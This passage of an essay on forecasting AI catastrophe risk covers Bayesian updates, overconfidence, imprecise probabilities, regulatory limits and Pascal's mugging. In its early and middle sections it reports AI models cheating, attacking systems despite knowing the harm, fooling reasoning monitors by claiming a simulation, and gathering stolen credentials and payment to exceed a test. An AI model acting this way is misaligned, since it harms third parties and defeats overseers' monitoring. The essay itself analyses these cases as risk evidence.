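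The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that an AI system can understand what people want and still not do it. o3 cheated even though it knew that its users did not want it to. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British incident in simulation. It found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other companies.

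But the models' understanding affected their behaviour. The research model stopped its attack when it realised that its targets were real, Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, and even Mythos 5 gave up when the evidence was clear enough. Bostrom's AI would have done none of this, because it would not care whether anyone had authorised the electrodes. The experiments on training also give some grounds for optimism. If a model generalises from the apparent intention behind its training examples, a developer who supplies well-intentioned examples may get good behaviour in situations that nobody thought to include.

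When one model judges another, training can reward whatever fools the judge. Even a judge with a good grasp of human values can be wrong about the facts. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

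Barnett's argument is therefore a good reason to lower the probability that human-level AI will go wrong because its makers couldn't express what they wanted. It is a much weaker reason to lower the probability that the AI will learn some other goal, as the coin-collecting agent did, or pursue a reasonable goal without restraint. Someone whose estimate rested mainly on stories about wishes should reduce it. Carlsmith's estimate would hardly change, since he already assumed the systems would understand people well.

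### How far should an estimate move?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Call a world dangerous if badly specified AI will kill billions of people in it, and safe if not. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. After new evidence,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | dangerous world) ÷ P(evidence | safe world).

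Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. A forecaster who started at one in a thousand had odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. A forecaster who started at 20% had odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%. The table shows the results for some other values.

| Starting estimate | Half as likely in a dangerous world | Twice as likely | Ten times as likely |
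|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 71% |

Two forecasters who start with different probabilities can both update correctly on the same evidence and still end up far apart. For a forecaster to move from 0.1% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

Few people would agree that the incidents of 2026 should multiply the odds of a dangerous world by even a factor of ten. A sceptic can say that companies in a safe world would also have rushed out powerful systems with imperfect training, and that some of those systems would also have broken into things they shouldn't. If such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, the factor is only 1.5. A prior estimate of 0.1% then rises to 0.15%, and one of 20% rises to 27%. A more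 worried forecaster may reply that developers in a safe world would already know how to train a system that respects limits, or would at least have caught the problem before release. That forecaster might lower the 60% to 10%, which makes the factor nine.

A forecaster who had already put the chance of bad specification at 20% can't justify raising their overall estimate tenfold on evidence of bad specification alone, because going from 20% to 100% only multiplies that estimate by five. The evidence would also have to show, for example, that such systems seek power or that people can't stop them.

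Investigators also looked for a clear case of an AI pursuing wider goals of its own in real systems, and their failure to find one is evidence too. Suppose such a case would have appeared by now in 50% of dangerous worlds and 5% of safe ones. Finding none would then have a 50% chance in a dangerous world and a 95% chance in a safe one, so it roughly halves the odds of danger. A forecaster who had multiplied those odds by ten because of the break-ins would now multiply them by about five overall.

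Anyone who counts related incidents as separate evidence will change their estimate far too much. If each of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents multiplied the odds by ten, together they would raise a probability of one in a thousand to 91%. But the same outside company built all four tests, the tests shared the same kind of fault, and one developer trained all the models, so the other three incidents were much less surprising after the first.

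An incident can change the risk as well as provide evidence about it. Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations. titotal expects early failures to make later disasters less likely by prompting precautions like this, so a forecaster who agrees might become slightly less worried after several embarrassing break-ins. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if the forecaster counts the response as part of the evidence.

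### Evidence a forecaster already expected

Someone who expected these incidents should not change their estimate much because of them. Carlsmith made a similar point in a 2023 essay about people who become much more worried each time a company releases a more impressive AI. He argued that if they expected AI to improve, their estimates should already have reflected most of that worry.

People can still sometimes predict which way an estimate will move. Carlsmith gives the example of travellers on a river who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they expect to see a sign a mile downstream saying so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. If their beliefs are consistent, the average of their possible future estimates, weighted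 by probability, equals their present estimate, because the 20% chance of a fall to zero balances the likely rise to 10%.

Nobody should therefore give more than a one-in-ten chance that their own estimate will ever grow tenfold. Someone whose estimate is one in a thousand today should be at least 90% sure that it will never reach 1%. David Thorstad, whose estimate is one in five million, should give no more than a one-in-10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%.

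The same rule limits how far the incidents of 2026 can move a forecaster's estimate. If a forecaster had already given the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, it can at most double the estimate. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 71% must have given the evidence no more than a 28% chance. For the sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1%, the limit is about 10%. Both limits come from the formula above. People who say that the break-ins greatly raised their estimate should therefore be able to say that in 2025 they would have thought such break-ins unlikely.

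Carlsmith thought he had failed a test of this kind. His original estimate of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once dangerous systems were possible, but when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He more than doubled the estimate soon afterwards, and suspected that he had not learned enough in between to justify the change and that the original number had been too low.

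He warned against using the rule to defend an old mistake. A forecaster who once said one in five million and now thinks 20% is more plausible should not stay near the old figure just to be consistent, because it may never have been a considered judgment. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of disaster should see less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%, and few people can be that sure that no good news is coming.

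Carlsmith also argued that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI is safe should generally expect to become more confident over the years, as the feared behaviour fails to appear or developers learn to prevent it. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's newer models reason in a biased way less often than its older ones, but its models did more serious harm in 2026 than any it had reported before.

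### Have the sceptics seen what they were waiting for?

Sceptics in the 2023 debate said they would be more worried if, among other things, METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) comes closest to part of this. It reports that the best models' success rate on tests of skills needed for self-copying rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These tests measured separate skills in controlled settings, and a system with most of those skills may still be unable to survive on the internet while people try to remove it. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a single copy of a model worked alone and did not try to evade oversight.

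The sceptics also wanted to know whether real AI systems would seek power in harmful ways, and Mythos 5 has done so in a limited sense. It needed an email address to get its malicious software accepted, and a phone number to get the email address. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Later it used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Carlsmith's argument predicts this pattern. But Mythos 5 sought money and access only for the exercise, and a phone number gives it very little power. A sceptic could reasonably count this as a partial demonstration and wait to see whether a system ever acquires resources it doesn't immediately need.

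None of these incidents bears on the remaining observation, the development of new lethal technologies. Breaking into a database does not show that a model could design a disease or a weapon, which is the step where many sceptics think an AI would fail.

The concerned participants were waiting mainly for progress in alignment research. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation is the kind of result they hoped to see. The company also has some evidence that additional alignment training contributed to the reduction in biased reasoning. However, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it knows that it is in a simulation, since models often give invalid reasons for thinking so. By that standard, a model that still does serious harm in 30% of runs is far from aligned.

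## Whether such small probabilities can be trusted

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move an estimate, but not to check whether the number they started with was reasonable. This matters most when the number is very small. Someone who says one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and never find out. Some critics think people who give such numbers are far too confident. Others think even 1% is too high for a claim with little support, or that nobody should put a number on this event at all.

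### The case against one in a million

In 2015, users of an online calculator chose how likely they thought dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01%. Several people complained that this was far too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at about one in a million or less. Scott Alexander answered them in "On Overconfidence", an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex.

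Someone who says one in a million, he argued, expects to be wrong about only one in a million similar statements. At 25 statements to a page, a million predictions about the next century's technology would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, and only one prediction could be wrong. Well-informed people have a poor record of ruling technologies out. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Dismissing human-level AI also looks less justified now, since by 2026 both experts and superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

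Alexander relied on experiments in which people answered factual questions and said how sure they were. He says people who claim to be 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time. He doesn't name the studies, but Yudkowsky (2008) describes very similar ones in a chapter on biases in judging global risks. In 1977 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give on being right.

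| Stated odds of being right | Errors if the odds were accurate | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% |

Alexander also mentions people who guessed how many numbers were in the Boston phone book. That example probably comes from Alpert and Raiffa, who asked people similar questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer fell outside 426 of 1,000 ranges. When another group set limits with 99.9% confidence, the right answer still fell outside them 40% of the time.

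Alexander made an exception for forecasters who have a sound model. Anyone can safely say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because the same statement about the other tickets would almost always be right. He compared this to darts. Only a superb player can promise to hit blue less than once in a million throws if half the target is blue, but a poor player can promise nearly as much if blue covers only a millionth of it. A sceptic about AI could reply that futures with a billion deaths are likewise a tiny share of the ways things could go.

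But the sceptic would also have to be extremely sure that their model is right. Alexander tells of investment bankers whose model gave a chance of one in 10^135 (a 1 followed by 135 zeros) that their trading strategy would miss its targets in a given year. The financial crisis came the next year, and the bank lost heavily. A tiny estimate also requires every route to the outcome to be very unlikely, including routes the forecaster may never have considered. If there is a 1% chance that people will genetically engineer geniuses, and a 1% chance that those geniuses would then invent human-level AI this century, the chance of such AI is at least one in 10,000.

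### Does one in a thousand do better?

A forecaster can include the possibility that their own reasoning is wrong:

risk = P(reasoning right) × risk if right + P(reasoning wrong) × risk if wrong.

Suppose there is practically no risk of a billion deaths if a sceptic's reasons for optimism are right, and a 5% risk if they are mistaken. If the sceptic is 98% sure of those reasons, the overall risk is 0.02 × 5%, or one in a thousand. To get down to one in a million, the sceptic could allow only a one-in-50,000 chance of being mistaken. People often have good grounds for being 98% sure of something, but hardly anyone can have good grounds for being 99.998% sure about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

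titotal's one in a thousand for a billion deaths is therefore easier to defend than the same writer's one in 500,000 for extinction. The difficulty of killing people in remote places does give the extinction figure some extra support. But if there is a 1% chance that titotal has misjudged the problem, and the risk of extinction would then be 1%, the estimate can't be lower than one in 10,000.

Even one in a thousand implies more certainty than most people can justify. In a survey Alexander examined of about 1,400 readers of the website LessWrong, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that they don't. So at least 80 of those 250 people were wrong, though each put their chance of being wrong at no more than one in a thousand.

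The table does not show that a stated one in a thousand really means 19%. Each question about causes of death had two possible answers, so someone who knew nothing would be wrong half the time, but someone who knew nothing about AI would not start by giving a billion deaths an even chance. The experiments do bear on the sceptic's 98%, because they show how often confident reasoning fails. If people who feel that sure are wrong 20% of the time, the risk in the example becomes 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. That is ten times the sceptic's original figure, but still well below the estimates of the most worried forecasters.

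The same evidence counts against people who are nearly certain of disaster. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as above 95%. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warned that people are tempted to use research on overconfidence only against their opponents. Alexander thought that two equally informed and clear-thinking people should not both end up 99.9% sure of opposite conclusions, because each should take the other's disagreement as a sign of having missed something.

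### Thorstad's objection to giving a claim 1%

Alexander expects people who give tiny probabilities to justify them, whereas David Thorstad, who put the risk in Carlsmith's report at one in five million, expects a justification from people who give larger ones. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) criticises people who answer objections to a bold claim by saying that it still deserves a probability of at least 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are huge.

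He mainly argues against the time of perils hypothesis, a claim about the distant future. On the strong version, existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. People who think preventing extinction now would be astronomically valuable need something like this to be true, because otherwise another disaster would probably soon end humanity. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell had argued that critics can't dismiss the hypothesis as unproven, since even a 1% chance of such high stakes would matter enormously.

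Thorstad replied that anyone can invent claims like this. He proposed the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to sit tied up and listen to endless Christmas carols, and said he would readily give it a probability below one in 10^100. Giving it 1% instead would not be modest. If several futures exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. At most 100 of them can have a probability of 1%, or 1,000 of them a probability of 0.1%, and people can easily imagine more futures than that. Most detailed claims about the distant future must therefore be very improbable, and anyone who gives one a higher probability has to argue for it. Even if each claim gets 1%, a conclusion that needs three independent claims to be true has a probability of only one in a million.

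Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. He also pointed out that the paper he was criticising called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which doesn't make its probability negligible.

Thorstad's argument shows that we shouldn't give badly specified AI a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing billions just because the number sounds cautious. It is a much weaker argument for putting the chance at one in five million. The time of perils hypothesis is a series of precise claims about the next million years, whereas AI could kill a billion people in many different ways. There is also evidence for parts of the claim about AI, unlike the one about the carols. Current systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and some have broken into other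 people's computers.

Thorstad's argument also doesn't determine what probability a forecaster should start with before considering this evidence. They will start close to zero if they compare an AI catastrophe with every future they can imagine, but at about 1%, by Laplace's rule, if they compare it with the 90 or so inventions that people might reasonably have feared.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

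Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust both high and low estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. To justify such restrictions, a forecaster would have to persuade a sceptic that the estimate is right, and they think the forecaster could argue only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. They write mainly about extinction, but most of their argument also applies to a billion deaths.

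Past cases are useful for estimating a probability if they resemble the one in question. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a car insurer, which has plenty of similar cases, might find that its estimates vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. Political upheavals are less alike, and extinction through AI resembles nothing that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents because none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, which supports their view. Still, they accept that resemblance is a matter of degree, and even a poor comparison can rule out some estimates. For instance, humanity's survival so far is evidence against a very high risk from each threatening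 invention.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Even so, published estimates of the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next century range from one in a million to one in 300 million. For AI, the main unknowns are future inventions and government decisions. No theory predicts those, so Carlsmith had to supply every number in his chain by judgment. The chain does at least let critics see which judgments they dispute.

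Without good precedents or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts with speculation that anyone might offer, and rarely with a quantitative model. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' answers differed by a factor of about 100 billion. Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch.

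Averaging forecasts helps on questions whose answers can be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the tournament's short-range forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's. But averaging can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share, and participants' short-range accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about long-range risk.

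### Why a good record proves so little

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a forecaster's record is such weak evidence about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Suppose the two answer different sets of questions and are graded by the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster more the less probability they gave to what happened. It would then take roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores better. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

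So many forecasts are necessary because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On those questions the two forecasters differ by less than a percentage point, and luck on all the other questions hides the difference. If they answer the same questions, luck affects their scores equally wherever they agree, so about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. To detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a thousand, a tester would need around ten thousand questions with true probabilities below that level.

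Researchers could run such a test on rare accidents or extreme weather. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, say that existing methods are poorly suited to judging forecasts of extreme outcomes, and they demonstrate a better one on rainfall in Europe. But skill at forecasting extreme rainfall may not carry over to forecasting what AI will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join AI safety or take up forecasting, and giving a high number can signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a number towards the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons for underestimation, but set them aside because they think people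 who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Who should have to justify a policy has no bearing on how large the risk is.

One reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. A government that refuses to use probability estimates still has to allow or restrict AI development, and people who might die if it chose wrong could reasonably object to either decision.

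Another reader pointed out that these estimates depend on what people do about the danger. If astronomers saw a large asteroid approaching, people would try to deflect it, and the forecast probability of an impact would be low if they were expected to succeed. It would be absurd to cite that low probability as a reason not to try. Christiano's and titotal's estimates both rely partly on people responding to the danger, so neither can be an argument against responding.

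### Harford's doubts and the case for stating a number

Many people first encountered P(doom) after Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, improved it by making forecasters define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether the event happened. This method doesn't work for a forecast that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

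Harford, an economist and columnist, points out that people make forecasts for many reasons besides accuracy, such as attracting attention or building a reputation. He worries that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He gives the example of planners at a large mainframe maker, who forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider what kind of machines would supply it. They might have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles.

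The planners forecast one quantity and neglected another that mattered more. A P(doom) given alone has the same fault. Forecasters can reduce it by saying what would happen at each step and how many people would die. Numbers can also help with Harford's worry about distraction. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause mass death this century, so anyone who thinks AI gets too much attention can cite their estimates.

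In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives another defence of the practice. He says that people who make decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Politicians who hold a hearing on extinction from AI, for example, must think the risk is big enough to deserve one. Once somebody writes down a number, others can say whether they think it is too high and why.

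Harford does see some value in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. These systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They also forecast losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which happen often enough for people to check some of the predictions. It would be encouraging if those predictions proved accurate, but as with Grilo's curves, small disasters may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

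### The same people, two very different answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has shown how unstable these estimates can be. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then asked the same group again, this time giving them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. This time people answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

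| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Their estimates of mass death also became much lower. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change mattered. In a follow-up it removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that they think the risk is very low. Someone who answers "2%" may mean the same thing. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once gave 15% as an *optimistic* estimate.

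The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Examples can improve an estimate, as Karger demonstrated by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But Karger did not yet know whether examples help on average. Nobody knows the right answer for extinction, so the institute can't tell which of its two results is closer.

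As of 2024 it had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. They have more practice with probabilities, and many had considered the subject before, so they would probably change their answers much less. But even a small part of this effect would matter. If superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI fell only a hundredfold, it would go from 0.38% to about one in 26,000. Until someone runs that test, a tenfold or even hundredfold difference between two estimates may partly reflect how people answered rather than what they believe about AI.

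### What a range can and cannot do

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain. Forecasters could acknowledge this uncertainty by giving a range, such as a 0.01% to 10% chance that badly specified AI would kill billions.

If that person can also say how likely each value in the range is, they can average the range into a single number. Equal weights on 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% give an average of about 2.8%, which is the probability to use for a bet. A person who uses *imprecise probabilities* declines to assign such weights. They treat the whole range as their belief because they think the evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

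This makes some policy decisions easier. Suppose a safety test is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.001%. Every value in the range is higher than that, so people who disagree a thousandfold about the danger can all support the test. But if a pause in AI development is justified only when the risk is above 1%, the range has values on both sides of the threshold, and anyone using it needs a further rule to decide. A cautious rule would use the top of the range, but then they would act exactly like someone who believes the risk is 10%, and anybody who could get a slightly higher number accepted could change the decision. Thorstad's complaint about unsupported probabilities would then apply again.

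Some people go further and say that AI risk involves Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can put a probability on, so it makes no sense to discuss how likely a disaster is. Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that a bank loses the same amount of money whether the uncertainty was Knightian or ordinary, and that it still has to decide how much to risk.

Ranges can also lead to bad choices. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an international treaty on AI is between 10% and 80%. One bet pays them $12 if there is a treaty and costs them $8 if there isn't. A second bet reverses these payoffs. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so they might refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee them a $4 gain.

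A range is also hard to narrow with evidence. If new evidence is ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, Bayes' rule turns a range of 0.01–10% into one of about 0.1–53%. The new range is wider in percentage points, although the ratio between its ends is smaller. A person who starts with the widest possible range, from 0% to 100%, can never narrow it, because no evidence can move either end. To learn anything, they would first have to rule out some values, which takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a single number.

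## What a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify

A government deciding how to respond to an estimate of the risk can start by calculating the expected deaths, which are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. A one-in-a-thousand chance that badly specified AI kills four billion people, half of humanity, comes to four million expected deaths. If the toll is one billion, as in titotal's estimate, it comes to one million.

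The calculation treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of four billion deaths, with no deaths otherwise, as equally bad as the certain loss of four million lives. Many people would consider the gamble worse, because a disaster that killed half of humanity might also destroy much of what keeps the survivors alive. Others care less about the gamble because the disaster will probably never happen.

### Limits that regulators set

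Regulators usually state their limits as one person's chance of being killed in a year. If half of humanity dies in one case out of a thousand, each person's risk is one in 2,000. Spread evenly over a century, that is one in 200,000 a year. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists several yearly limits, shown here with their equivalents over a century:

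| Risk of death | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for large industrial plants | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Dutch limit for existing facilities | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Dutch limit for new facilities | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| US limit for nuclear facilities | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| AI, if the chance of four billion deaths is 0.1% | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% |

The AI risk is a twentieth of the British limit and five times the American one. If all the danger fell within a decade, the risk in those years would be one in 20,000, which is half the British limit and 50 times the American one.

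The American limit is unusual because it is set as a share of another risk, not as a probability of disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the goal allows reactor accidents to kill one in two million. The NRC's policy statement was not itself a regulation, but it influenced several.

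Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained to inspectors how to apply the bands to sites that store dangerous chemicals. In the top band, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the bottom band, following good practice is normally enough. In the middle band, the operator must adopt any reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators at the top of the middle band should pay up to ten times the benefit.

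These rules were written for a plant that might kill its neighbours, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere at once. HSE recognised that public concern about a hazard often matters more than any individual's risk in deciding whether the hazard is acceptable, but it did not force companies to reduce a risk solely because one accident could kill many people. Its inspectors judged large accidents mainly by expected deaths. By that measure, a 0.1% chance of four billion deaths over a century amounts to an expected 40,000 deaths a year.

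### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also lead to absurd conclusions. In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God a good bet. Philosophers have since imagined a case called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic. Suppose the victim thinks there is only a one-in-10^20 chance that the mugger can do it. If the mugger threatens to kill 10^40 people, the expected number of deaths is 10^20, far more than enough to justify handing over five dollars.

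*Pascal's mugging* describes one possible defence, which is to assume that the chance of anyone having the power to affect 10^n people is about one in 10^n. Threatening more people then gains the mugger nothing. Applied mechanically, this rule would put the chance of AI killing four billion people at about one in four billion. But it can only be a starting point, since the leaders of some nuclear states can already affect billions of people.

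In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews accused people who worry about AI of falling for this kind of reasoning. He had attended an effective altruism conference at Google's offices, where some participants argued that preventing extinction matters more than fighting poverty. They relied on Bostrom's estimate that 10^52 people could live in the future, so many that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh any good done today. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces part of Matthews's article, including the example of a wizard who wants $10 for a spell to save humanity.

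Matthews objected that nobody knows the relevant probabilities. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might reduce the risk of extinction by 10^-17, in which case it would save an astronomical number of expected lives. Or it might reduce the risk by something like 10^-66 and save almost none. He thought the argument required people to tell these two numbers apart.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people can tell them apart, because hardly anything is as unlikely as 10^-66. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and he lands on a building that terrorists then blow up. Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders also tie in the presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10^-65, ten times the number Matthews had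 suggested for a donation. He argued that even invented numbers have to be believable. He also pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids fairly well, so anyone who rejects the argument for AI must explain why it doesn't work for asteroids.

Alexander was right about 10^-66, but a weaker version of Matthews's objection still holds. Suppose we ignore future generations and consider only a disaster that kills four billion people. If a $1,000 donation reduces its probability by 10^-10, saving a life costs $2,500. If the donation reduces it by 10^-17, saving a life costs $25 billion. Neither reduction is absurd in the way that 10^-66 is, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

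Alexander added that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on Pascal's argument and rarely uses it. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) also denied that MIRI's work rested on a very small chance of disaster.

### Is one in a thousand an ordinary probability?

People routinely act on one-in-a-thousand risks. A homeowner with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing a $400,000 house to fire has an expected loss of $400 a year, and many would pay more than that for insurance. Insurance can't compensate people for their own deaths, so prevention is a closer comparison. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airlines train every pilot to land with a failed engine, and nobody considers this training a case of Pascal's mugging.

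Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this argument about a 1% risk of extinction, the number its author would guess if forced to choose one. For comparison, about 1% of Americans are in prison, and about 1% of people have red hair. The author thinks people can reason fairly well about a one-in-10,000 chance, but expects them to confuse themselves at around one in a billion.

People can handle probabilities well below one in a thousand. There is no agreed point below which a probability is too small to act on, and the evidence behind it may matter as well as its size. Someone who distrusts the judgment behind an estimate for AI can lower it, but should then act on the lower number instead of ignoring the risk.

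*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also describes the optimiser's curse. When people choose the project that looks best out of several, they tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated. The error is likely to be larger when the estimates are more speculative. This is a reason to discount the promised benefits of AI safety projects, even for someone who is confident that the danger is real.

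### What matters is how far an action lowers the risk

The best defence of the comparison with Pascal came from a reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety. The reader argued that the risk of extinction may be substantial, but a typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount. A project can't reduce a risk by more than its full size, and most projects will reduce it by far less.

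A research programme that cut a 0.1% risk by one hundredth would lower it to 0.099%, a change of one in 100,000. With four billion lives at stake, that would save 40,000 lives in expectation. If the programme cost $1 billion, it would spend $25,000 per expected life saved. At HSE's 2008 value per life, the benefit would be worth £66 billion.

A programme that cuts a 10% risk by only one part in 100,000 saves 4,000 expected lives, a tenth as many as in the previous case, although the risk is a hundred times as great. A person who puts the risk at one in a thousand and knows of a useful safety measure may therefore have more reason to act than someone who puts it at 10% but doesn't know what would help.

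The weak point of the example is the assumption that the programme lowers the risk by one hundredth. Nobody could observe the risk falling from 0.1% to 0.099%, so supporters would have to estimate the programme's effect from indirect evidence, such as how often it catches dangerous behaviour in tests. The programme might also do harm, for instance by giving a company false confidence. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved is only 8,000.

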